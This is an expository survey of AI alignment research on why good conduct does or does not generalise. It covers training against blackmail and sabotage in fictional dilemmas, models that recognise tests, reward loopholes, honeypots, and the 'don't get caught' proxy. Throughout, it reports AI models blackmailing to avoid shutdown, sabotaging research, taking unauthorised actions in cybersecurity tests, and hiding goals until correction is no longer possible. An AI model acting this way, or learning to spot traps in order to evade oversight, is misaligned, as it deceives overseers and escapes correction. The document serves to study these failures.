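In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in Anthropic's own Claude 4 models. Nearly all of those models' harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools, but the AI in the dilemmas uses tools and acts on its own. The researchers concluded that the behavior came from this gap in the training rather than from a harmful incentive. Where the training gave no guidance, the models fell back on patterns from pretraining, probably including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

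One experiment exposed a surface feature directly. In a test where the AI can sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A name has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable, so some of the model's good conduct depended on a proxy. (The rate was still quite high under the name Claude.)

The researchers first tried training on dilemmas like those in the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. A second model removed every transcript in which the AI took the unethical option. The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (word fragments), using supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to give the responses it is shown.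 Average misconduct on three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then had Claude write the responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, and deleted that instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. Claude declined the unethical option in these transcripts too, but spent more of its response on its ethical obligations. Training on them cut misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

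Separation cannot explain this improvement, because the dilemmas and final choices were of the same kind in both datasets. The improvement more likely came from responses that explained the choice, which ruled out some of the possible reasons for it. If a transcript shows little more than the right choice, the AI could have declined to sabotage its rival because sabotage is wrong, or because it might get caught.

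The extra instruction may also have changed less visible details of the transcripts. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning and resorted to blackmail in the same kind of dilemma. For some small sets of prompts, they found that having a different model write the responses removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts did not. Filtered transcripts can evidently still carry traits of the model that wrote them, though Engels and Nanda don't know which details carry those traits. Since the extra instruction changed how Claude wrote as well as what reasons it gave, the 3% figure reflects more than the value of good reasons.

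### Giving advice instead of facing the dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues obtained their best result with conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the AI gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on a larger part of the network without human approval. The AI declines to recommend a number, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

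Models trained on 3 million tokens of such advice did as well on the tests as models trained on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. To write the data, Claude first drafted a prompt describing a situation based on part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. It then improved the prompt, drafted a response, and rewrote the response while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. The researchers also left out some of these steps to see which mattered.

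| Training data | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, filtered for the right choice | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas with more ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of the response | 19% |
| Advice, without the rewrite of the prompt | 2% |
| Advice, all steps, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

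Moving from dilemmas to advice achieved little by itself, since misconduct stayed at 19% without the final rewrite. The advice data also did not separate good conduct from the chat format, because in every conversation the AI was talking to a user and had no chance to do harm with tools. The model's behavior with tools still improved, presumably because the explanations strengthened a concept it already had and could apply there.

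The distance between the training data and the test may matter more for behaviour outside the test. In a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice showed less misaligned behaviour overall than the models trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from those dilemmas it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like those in a test can hide a problem without solving it.

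Neither comparison isolates the effect of variety. The released models differ in many other ways, and only the advice data had the final rewrite, which turned out to be very important. A cleaner experiment would apply the same rewrite to the test-like dilemmas and repeat the audit.

### Tools that the task does not need

Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues comes closest to separating good conduct from a surface feature. The researchers trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 with reinforcement learning. The original environments covered many topics, but in most of them the user message contained a harmful request or an attempt to trick the model, and the system prompt was short or absent. The researchers kept the user messages and added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described circumstances that supposedly made helping acceptable.

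The new environments still looked unlike the tests, because the tools were never useful for the request and a human user was always present. Mixing these environments into training nevertheless made the model improve faster on the tests, by a small but significant margin.

This resembles editing a proxy while leaving the concept alone, because the request stayed the same and its surroundings changed. A model that refuses only when no tools are available would lose reward in the new environments, but one that refuses whenever the user asks for something plainly harmful would still succeed in most of them. The gain may have been small because no environment had the model come across a harmful shortcut during an innocent task, as happens in the tests. The tools and the system prompts also changed together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

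Researchers varied the share of separating cases in the grid worlds until they found how large it had to be. Kutasov and colleagues did not run a comparable test, and doing so would be difficult because a single conversation can separate good conduct from one surface feature while good conduct still coincides with several others.

### The same conversations with a different reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested a broader intervention at OpenAI. They listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model combined them into realistic conversations, each with its own scoring criteria. In one, a user wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a VIP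 visit in 50 minutes. This would require updating the robots' firmware while most of them are working. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain.

The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained on the ordinary mixture using the same amount of computation. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. On 53 other evaluations, on topics such as deception, cheating on coding tasks and medical advice, the new model did better on 44, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

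To separate the effect of the situations from the effect of the reward, the researchers trained a control model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. The control did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. A conversation in which pleasing the user conflicts with honesty therefore separates the two only if the scoring penalises the model for choosing to please the user.

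It is less clear how much the variety of domains contributed. In another run, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations, so the model could have fitted them all by learning to behave well only on medical questions. It still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks, its score for good conduct rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another model, trained on conversations from every domain except health and science, improved on health evaluations.

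Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that training strengthened general traits that the model could already express. If so, language models, like the robot that learned to follow instructions from a third object, may often prefer the general rule even when their training data fit a narrower one. This preference is useful, but nothing in the health conversations requires it. It can also be harmful, since earlier studies found that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can cause misconduct in unrelated areas.

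Refusals account for part of the change. The new model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chats, it refused 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. Even in cases where neither model refused, the new model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The gains were also smaller on realistic inputs. Across the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, the new model did better on 14 and gained 3.6 points on average, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The evaluations based on real traffic may have had less room for improvement, or some of the gain may depend on scenes that look like tests.

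The new model was also more robust to attempts to make it behave badly. When a prompt told both models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. The new model also held up better when fine-tuned on bad medical advice, but the researchers compared it with a model that had had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might explain some of the difference.

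### When demonstrations fit several values

Designers can also leave the demonstrations ambiguous and tell the model beforehand how to interpret them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) do this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers train the model on many artificial documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

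Their simplest experiment used demonstrations of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These could reflect a preference for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. The researchers wrote two specs, one attributing the choices to affordability and the other to pro-American values, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese demonstrations. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

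The demonstrations contained no cases that separated these two values, so the documents had to separate them. The documents had a weaker effect when they were followed by general fine-tuning without the cheese demonstrations, so the model seems to have needed the demonstrations to act on the documents' content.

The researchers also tried the method on a dilemma in which an AI that handles company email discovers that the company may replace it. The AI can prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data were short, single-exchange conversations. Training on documents and then on these conversations reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on responses that included written reasoning, left misconduct at 48% and 14%, respectively.

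The documents made the jump from short chats to an agent with tools smaller than it looks. The spec discussed self-preservation at length, including how fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The model had therefore already read about the temptation that the test presents. The experiment shows that explanations can carry over from reading to action, but it provides less evidence about temptations that the spec does not cover.

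Models trained on 41 million tokens of documents needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same level of misconduct, not counting the documents themselves. With enough fine-tuning data that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, but misconduct in both versions was then too close to zero to measure a difference.

The researchers also compared a spec containing five bare rules with two longer versions, one adding reasons and the other adding detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misconduct. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did so in 20% of cases, but adding subrules lowered the rate to 12% and adding reasons lowered it to 2%. Rules are apparently easier to reinterpret this way when their purpose isn't stated.

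Kutasov and colleagues used a similar method with documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The advantage over a model trained without such documents also lasted through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues got their improvements without preparatory documents, so such documents are helpful but not always necessary.

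### Widening the decisions as well as the contexts

The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that developers should include the decisions they are most worried about in training, instead of hoping that good conduct in small tasks will extend to those decisions. It compares alignment with recognising forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four, but it may fail with two or six, and will do worse still with a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table. A chatbot in a position to run the world would be at least as far from its training examples.

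The essay proposes broadening the training set in two ways. The first is to add new types of decision. For example, a user might argue convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to avert a disaster, or the model might realise that it could steer people towards a world they would like better. The second is to vary the context of each decision, including its length, its details and how much the model can reason before answering. Varying the context works like domain randomization and separates good conduct from surface features. New types of decision can separate good conduct from proxies closer to it, such as doing whatever the user argues for. Developers would need to devote only a small part of training to such scenarios.

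In the comments, one reader asks which dimensions designers should broaden, since text has no obvious equivalent of lighting or viewing angle. The reader also worries that covering even slightly more of such a large space would spread the examples very thinly. The essay's author replies that nobody really knows, and warns that a network may have separate representations of honesty and of honesty when someone can tell, and that training could strengthen the second one.

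Training examples can also fail because they conflict with the rest of training. If most of a model's training rewards seeking power, a few examples in which it concludes that it would never seek power may not hold up when the model reasons carefully. The essay compares such examples to a lie that an intelligent system might eventually see through.

In experiments at Anthropic, however, training on thousands of correct choices in high-stakes scenes had little effect when the responses lacked good reasons, while training on good advice about other people's problems carried over to those scenes. Adding new types of decision may therefore work best when the demonstrations explain the right choice, or when the explanation counts toward the score.

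### Scenes that look like tests

A commenter on the same essay objects that Anthropic had already tried the proposal with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model mainly became better at noticing tests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model got a seemingly perfect score of 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it had realised that they were tests. The essay's author had assumed that the model accidentally saw similar tests in pretraining, but accepts the objection and calls it "really bad news for alignment in general".

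The training was plausibly responsible. Kutasov and colleagues confirm that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas similar to the tests. If these dilemmas had a recognisable style that ordinary tasks lacked, the model could have learned to behave well in response to that style. It would then be a naturally occurring version of the models that were built to answer correctly only under one label. But the evidence is circumstantial, because nobody in this exchange compares models trained with and without the dilemmas. A more capable model might also recognise tests without any such training.

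A model's answers are not enough to establish that it takes a scene to be real, because it may be reacting to a test it never mentions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate a model's internal activity into text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting text revealed cases where the model was treating a situation as an evaluation without saying so.

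The essay's author suggests that the training scenes were too few and too similar, and that more varied contexts might help. Kutasov and colleagues took some steps toward this when they generated their data. They told Claude that too many system prompts began with "You are", and that users introduced themselves by name or wrote long, tidy messages, which real people seldom do. They also objected to prompts that described tools or information the model could see it did not have. For the artificial documents, they banned overused names such as Chen and Sarah. Any of these patterns could mark a scene as artificial, and there may be others that no one has noticed and removed.

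### Narrow effects and broad averages

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is much less encouraging than the experiments. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Other recent work suggests the opposite. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. But public benchmarks already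 measure all ten problems well, so the agents knew what they were trying to fix.

Events outside the benchmarks support Lindsey's view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses several cybersecurity tests in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. The company blamed its own operational security, but also motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which is close to what the fictional dilemmas measure. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, came out after Anthropic began using the methods of Kutasov and colleagues in its released models, so it was presumably trained with them.

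The positive results are consistent with Lindsey's judgement. A model can improve on average over 53 evaluations without improving in some contexts, and a fall in average misconduct from 22% to 1% on three tests is little evidence of how it would behave on a long hacking task. The experiments show that improvement can extend to situations that look very different from the training data, but they don't yet give developers a way to predict which situations it will miss.

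Kutasov and colleagues found one such limit in their own models. A model trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes. The difference persisted when they added good demonstrations, and it was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. Training environments could fairly easily use other names for the AI, or no name, while rewarding the same conduct.

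## Proxies that no training environment can separate

Some proxies, unlike an AI's name, differ from the intended concept only in situations that the reward function scores wrongly. Training on those situations strengthens the proxy, no matter how varied they are.

The argument for this has three premises:

1. Learning moves an AI's values towards whatever actually earns reward.
2. The reward function departs from the intended concept somewhere.
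3. A separating case teaches the intended concept only if the reward is right in that case.

Together they imply that varied training teaches an AI to value what the reward function tracks, which may not be what the designers meant.

Premise 1 describes a tendency, since agents can keep a proxy long after their training data rule it out. Premise 2 is false in the maze, where a few lines of code can check whether the mouse has touched the cheese. It is far more plausible for concepts such as human well-being. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes invites readers to write a reward function for well-being and offers to find the loophole. An AI rewarded for human feedback can force people to praise it, and one rewarded for signs of happiness can alter people to show more of them. These examples don't prove that every such reward function has a loophole, but I know of none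 without one.

One proxy has no separating case in any environment. Suppose an AI wants whatever the reward function scores highly, so that its goal $\tilde R$ is the written reward $R$ itself. Any policy $\tilde\pi$ that is optimal for this goal earns the highest possible return on every level:

$$J_R(\tilde\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi}J_R(\pi,\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

As Byrnes points out in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, a value function that assigns value to reward for its own sake is consistent with every possible history of rewards. So no training level can distinguish this proxy from the intended concept, and an adversary that searches for regret finds none. The guarantee for minimax regret assumes that the reward is correct.

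### Lies that nobody notices

Byrnes's main example in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) is honesty. He calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on what an AI visibly does and on the state of the world. A programmer might want such a function to penalise lying, but it can penalise only the lies that someone detects. The rules "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" differ when a lie goes unnoticed, and in that case the AI keeps the reward.

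| What happens | Honest | Not caught lying | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lie that someone notices | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie that nobody notices | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A toy value function with one weight per feature can fit this table in only one way. The unnoticed lie requires a weight of 1 on not getting caught, which leaves 0 for honesty. The unnoticed lie separates the two features, as cheese outside the corner did in the maze, but here the credit moves to the proxy. An honest answer that someone mistakes for a lie also shifts credit to the proxy, because the AI was honest and earned nothing.

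Better detection slows this process but doesn't change the outcome. Suppose unnoticed lies make up 2% of cases and honest answers the rest. With a step size of 0.01, as in the earlier linear example, the remaining error in assigning credit to the features halves roughly every 7,000 updates. If the share of unnoticed lies is 0.2%, the error halves roughly every 70,000 updates. Byrnes doubts that anyone can get that share down to zero, because an AI learns to follow rules partly by breaking them, and nobody will catch every subtle violation.

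Even if honesty is the simpler rule, the AI may still learn the proxy. Byrnes argues that learned value functions can already handle exceptions. If MuZero, a game-playing system, can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue, a future AI can learn that breaking rules is bad except when nobody will find out. A preference for simplicity can decide between two rules that fit the training rewards equally well, but here the proxy fits them better because some lies went unnoticed.

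He also doubts that honesty is simpler, since both rules require a model of what the other person believes. He expects the AI to learn "don't get caught" first, because a person who catches a lie reacts at once. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) makes a similar point about coming across as honest, which helps an AI predict how people will react. These are conjectures about a kind of AI that nobody has built, and no experiment has tested them.

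Byrnes applies the argument to brain-like AGI and to language models that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning. He thinks most current language models get more of theirs from pretraining, which may be why good conduct often generalized in the experiments on advice and beneficial traits. But language models can also exploit a faulty reward. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study in which models trained by reinforcement learning found and used loopholes.

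A reader commenting on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* objects that Byrnes should conclude that this might happen, not that it must. The toy example supports the milder conclusion. It shows the direction in which training pushes an AI, but a real AI may stop learning long before it reaches the end point, and Byrnes grants that reinforcement learning seldom finds the best possible policy.

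### When two goals fit the same training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem more generally. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of conditions under which the designers can train. The training environment is ambiguous between the training goal $U$ and another goal $\tilde U$ if both goals have the same optimal policies under all of those conditions:

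$$\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb E_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb E_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde U]\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal S$$

Goal-environment ambiguity requires every policy that is optimal for the true goal to also be optimal for the proxy, which makes it a slightly stronger condition than having only non-distinguishing levels.

Their lemma adds two assumptions. The first is that the goals diverge substantially somewhere outside $\mathcal S$, so that every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ scores very badly on $U$ there. The second is that training may produce any agent that performs optimally throughout $\mathcal S$. Training may then produce an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ in the new conditions, because an agent that is optimal for $U$ in training and for $\tilde U$ everywhere else performs optimally throughout $\mathcal S$.

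The paper applies the lemma to the problem of getting an AI to report what it believes about things humans cannot observe. In one example, an AI learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the AI could learn either to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would say. The two policies give the same answers until the AI judges code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot.

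An evaluator can do no better than reward the answer it considers most likely. If $Y$ is the truth, $D$ is the AI's answer and $O_E$ is what the evaluator observes, then, leaving ties aside,

$$U=1\ \text{ if }\ D=\arg\max_{y}\Pr(Y=y\mid O_E),\qquad U=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

An evaluation simulator is an AI that always gives the evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally by this reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that training may still produce one if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere.

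If designers include the code that fools the engineer in the training environment, they reward wrong answers, but if they leave it out, the concept and the proxy agree on every training example.

The AI gains by copying the engineer's mistakes only if it can predict them. If the engineer mislabels one snippet in twenty at random, the honest answer still earns the most reward on average. But if the engineer always misses a particular kind of overflow error, the AI earns more by saying that code with that error is correct. More labels from the same engineer would average out the random mistakes but make the consistent one easier to learn.

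The word "impossibility" in the paper's title means that certainty is impossible. The results assume that training does not favour one agent over another that does equally well, but real learners often favour one rule, as the robot trained with a third object did. The theorems also don't cover methods that examine what an AI believes as well as what it answers.

### Updating desires too much or too little

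If training eventually pushes an AI's desires towards the errors in its reward function, designers might stop updating the desires before that happens. The world-model would have to keep learning, or the AI would soon be useless. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* is mostly about this idea, and Byrnes concludes that it leads to a dilemma.

The more the AI updates its desires, the better they fit the reward function, including its loopholes, which leads to specification gaming. If the updates stop, the AI keeps whatever desires it has by then. Those desires depend on what it happened to learn early, and therefore on its training environment and perhaps even on the random seed. Byrnes calls this path-dependence and considers it the lesser problem, though it makes the outcome harder to predict than specification gaming, where anyone can read the reward function and think about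 what would maximise it.

The greater problem is that the concepts themselves change. "Helpfulness" and "human flourishing" are bundles of associations, and an AI's associations shift as it learns. Sooner or later it will consider an action that fits some of them and conflicts with others, such as talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person who was unsure whether this was helpful would imagine it from several angles and notice how each one felt. An AI with frozen desires has no such reactions to consult, and Byrnes can't say what it would do. It might form a preference almost at random, or replace the old concept with new ones that it doesn't care about. (Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables.)

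Byrnes thinks people underestimate the problem because their concept of human flourishing always appears to extend correctly to strange futures. When they ask whether such a future counts as flourishing, they are largely asking whether it seems good to them.

One reader of the essay is less worried, arguing that much of human morality comes from culture and reasoning instead of innate reactions. For most of history, the reader notes, people lived alongside slaves without objecting, and utilitarian ideas became widespread only recently. The reader adds that Claude already reasons well about somewhat unfamiliar moral questions. Byrnes anticipates a version of this point in a footnote, saying that science-fiction scenarios are not really unfamiliar to a language model because the internet is full of them. Neither Byrnes nor the reader has a test for situations that are new to everyone.

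Stopping all updates at a fixed time, as engineers do to prevent overfitting, works only if the AI learns the right desire first. If it learns "don't get caught" before it learns honesty, stopping early preserves the proxy. Byrnes therefore considers more selective limits, where programmers could find the concept of human flourishing in the world-model, set its value very high by hand, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. The concept itself may still drift.

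An AI could also limit its own updates, like a person who refuses an addictive drug. This helps if the AI's desires are already good, but if they are bad, the AI may avoid the separating cases that would correct them.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* returns to the dilemma a year later. Byrnes still finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but he leans towards continued updating, partly because people already live that way. He hopes that a well-designed AGI would use foresight to protect the values that matter to it.

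### Planted cases and chances that nobody can stage

Designers can get the reward right in a hard case if they set up the case themselves. For example, they can hide a subtle bug in a program, record where it is, and penalise an AI that calls the program correct. Honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave that designers secretly monitor, use the same idea.

Suppose an honest answer earns 10 points, an unnoticed lie 12 and a caught lie 0. If the designers plant a third of the opportunities to lie and the AI can't tell which, lying earns 8 points on average, less than honesty. If the AI learns to recognise the planted cases, it can be honest in those and lie in the others, for an average of about 11.3. The designers would then see only honest answers in the cases they had planted.

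Byrnes expects this to happen with capable AIs. He compares a caught AI to someone who buys a bad scone, concludes that this scone was bad, and still likes good ones. The AI likewise learns which opportunities are traps. He also compares it to a prisoner who has been caught escaping and harshly punished several times. Nobody would expect the prisoner to stay in his cell if the guards were dead and the gates open.

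The prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, whereas an AI that encounters honeypots from the start might never come to value lying. For that to happen, the honeypots would have to outweigh every real lie that earns a reward. Byrnes recommends using honeypots to check an AI's motives, not as the main way to shape them.

Some opportunities are too dangerous to include in training. If an AI had a real opportunity to seize power and took it, nobody could then penalise it. A staged opportunity is safe, but it has to convince the model, and models already recognise some tests.

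Good behaviour in a staged case is also hard to interpret. Suppose an AI believes with probability $p$ that the opportunity is staged. It expects to lose $c$ if it falls for a trap and to gain $g$ if the opportunity is real. It will decline whenever

$$p\,c>(1-p)\,g$$

even if it would like to take over. With equal stakes, it declines whenever it thinks a trap is more likely than not. The refusal may keep people safe for the time being, but it says little about what the AI would do if it were sure.

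Developers now deal with bad behaviour by watching for it, switching the system off, and changing the reward or the environment. In Coast Runners, for example, they could reward the boat for passing waypoints, or remove the objects it circles to collect points. Byrnes argues that this will fail once an AI can plan around its developers. An AI that expects them to correct it has a reason to hide what it wants, just as people planning a coup usually wait until they think it will succeed. Developers could therefore correct an AI successfully for a long time and then fail without warning.

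### Growing up in a designed world

Jake Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) proposes to make staged choices convincing by raising AIs in simulated societies, where they would grow up, cooperate and compete without learning that they are in a simulation. Ideally, they would lack even the concepts needed to suspect it. The simulation's storylines would lead to situations in which one agent's choices matter a great deal to others, and panels of human judges would score how well the agent served the others' interests.

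In the last test, one agent gains magical powers over its world. It can resurrect and empower everyone else at the cost of its own life, or it can rule forever and leave them dead. The designers could also copy the other agents out of several simulations and ask the copies which winner's world they would rather live in.

The agents never see the judges' scores, and the scores don't update their values. Designers use the scores to choose between designs for the agents' minds, then try the better designs at a larger scale. An agent therefore can't learn to please the judges, which removes one version of the proxy "don't get caught", but it could still learn to avoid being caught by the other inhabitants. Selecting designs by score also creates some pressure to fool the judges, but much less than training would, because picking the best of 1,000 designs conveys only about 10 bits of information.

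*Blog post review* (2022), a summary of Cannell's essay, says the essay has potentially important implications for alignment. The main difficulty is that the simulated world must be realistic enough for its results to be meaningful, but simple enough that the agent doesn't discover it is in a simulation. An agent that has never heard of computers can't do much useful work in the real world. Once it learns about them, it is in a situation that the simulation never tested, and it may gain abilities that the simulation didn't have the computing power to support.

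Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how training might lead an AI to want to make diamonds, a goal that designers can check. Choosing diamonds avoids the complexity of human values, so the plan would count as a success even if the AI killed everyone, as long as it really cared about diamonds.

In Turner's story, the AI first learns to predict its sensory data, which gives it a concept of diamonds. It then imitates people who move towards diamonds in a simulation, and earns reward for getting near diamonds itself. The designers try to make diamonds its main value early on, so that it keeps this value when it later becomes able to understand and protect its own values. The plan relies on path-dependence, because the right desire has to come first.

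Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards them, not an AGI. He also expected the AI to come to value related things, such as glittering objects, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. Turner agreed that getting the right concept was a likely point of failure, but thought fairly simple changes to the training could plausibly fix it.

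Glitter and cut are ordinary proxies for being a diamond. Designers could separate them from the real thing with glass imitations and rough diamonds, as long as they rewarded the right stones. If they mislabelled some stones in a predictable way, the AI could learn the pattern of errors without understanding how the labelling worked.

*Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* argues that such plans, which call for a carefully chosen curriculum and reward, include steps nobody yet knows how to carry out. Even if Turner's plan worked for diamonds, it would not show how to reward honesty when the designers can't tell who is lying.

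### Asking which goal was meant

Cases that separate a concept from its proxies can be useful even without reward, if someone who knows the answer can interpret them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this in *CoinRun* with a proprietary algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They trained an agent as usual, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward.

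ACE compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at one typical image for each candidate and pick the intended goal, a choice that requires one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of the chosen reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and pursued the average of the two candidates.

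| Agent | Share of 50,000 test levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The simple rule shows how often an agent hits the coin by accident. The ordinarily trained agent beat the rule by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because it was better at avoiding monsters and pits. The agent trained using ACE with the human choice beat the rule by 16.2 points and turned back for coins it had passed, but it still missed the coin on more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how an agent rewarded for reaching moved coins would have done, so it's hard to tell how many of the misses came from a lack of skill. They tested only one game, and outsiders can't examine the algorithm.

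The person's choice supplied information missing from the reward, and the choice was easy because anyone can see whether a character has reached a coin. If the intended concept were honesty, one image might show a user who has learned the truth and the other a user whom the AI has convincingly deceived. The two images would look alike to anyone who didn't already know the facts.

An agent can also ask an expert for help when a situation seems unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun and found that asking for help improved performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent tended to ask only after it had made a mistake. The paper suggests that the agent had no internal representation of the coin, so a coin in the wrong place would not have seemed unusual.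 Access to an expert therefore does little for an agent that doesn't notice the relevant difference or would rather not be corrected.

### Rewarding thoughts as well as actions

An AI would no longer be rewarded for unnoticed lies if the reward function could respond to its thoughts. Byrnes believes that human compassion works this way. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers to get his spouse a bubble tea if he agrees to the destruction of a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant. He attributes this to the brain's reward function responding to that thought.

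Such a reward changes the third row of the table about lying. The AI knows that it is deceiving someone, so a reward function that could detect that knowledge would penalise the lie even if everyone else believed it. The unnoticed lie would then be a correct separating case and would teach honesty.

In 2025, Byrnes thought compassion survives partly because the brain limits when it updates. When faces and voices are present, people learn what others' feelings are like, and they don't unlearn it when nobody is there. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* partly retracts this. Byrnes now thinks it matters more that the reward depends on the right thing, here the belief that the aliens are happy. Limiting updates alone leads to phobias and risk aversion, not kindness.

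To build something similar, programmers would have to find the relevant thoughts in a world-model that the AGI had learned by itself. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI watch many videos of people, then searching its world-model for the concepts that represent human emotions and labelling them. The code could then reward the AGI for thinking that someone is happy or approves of it.

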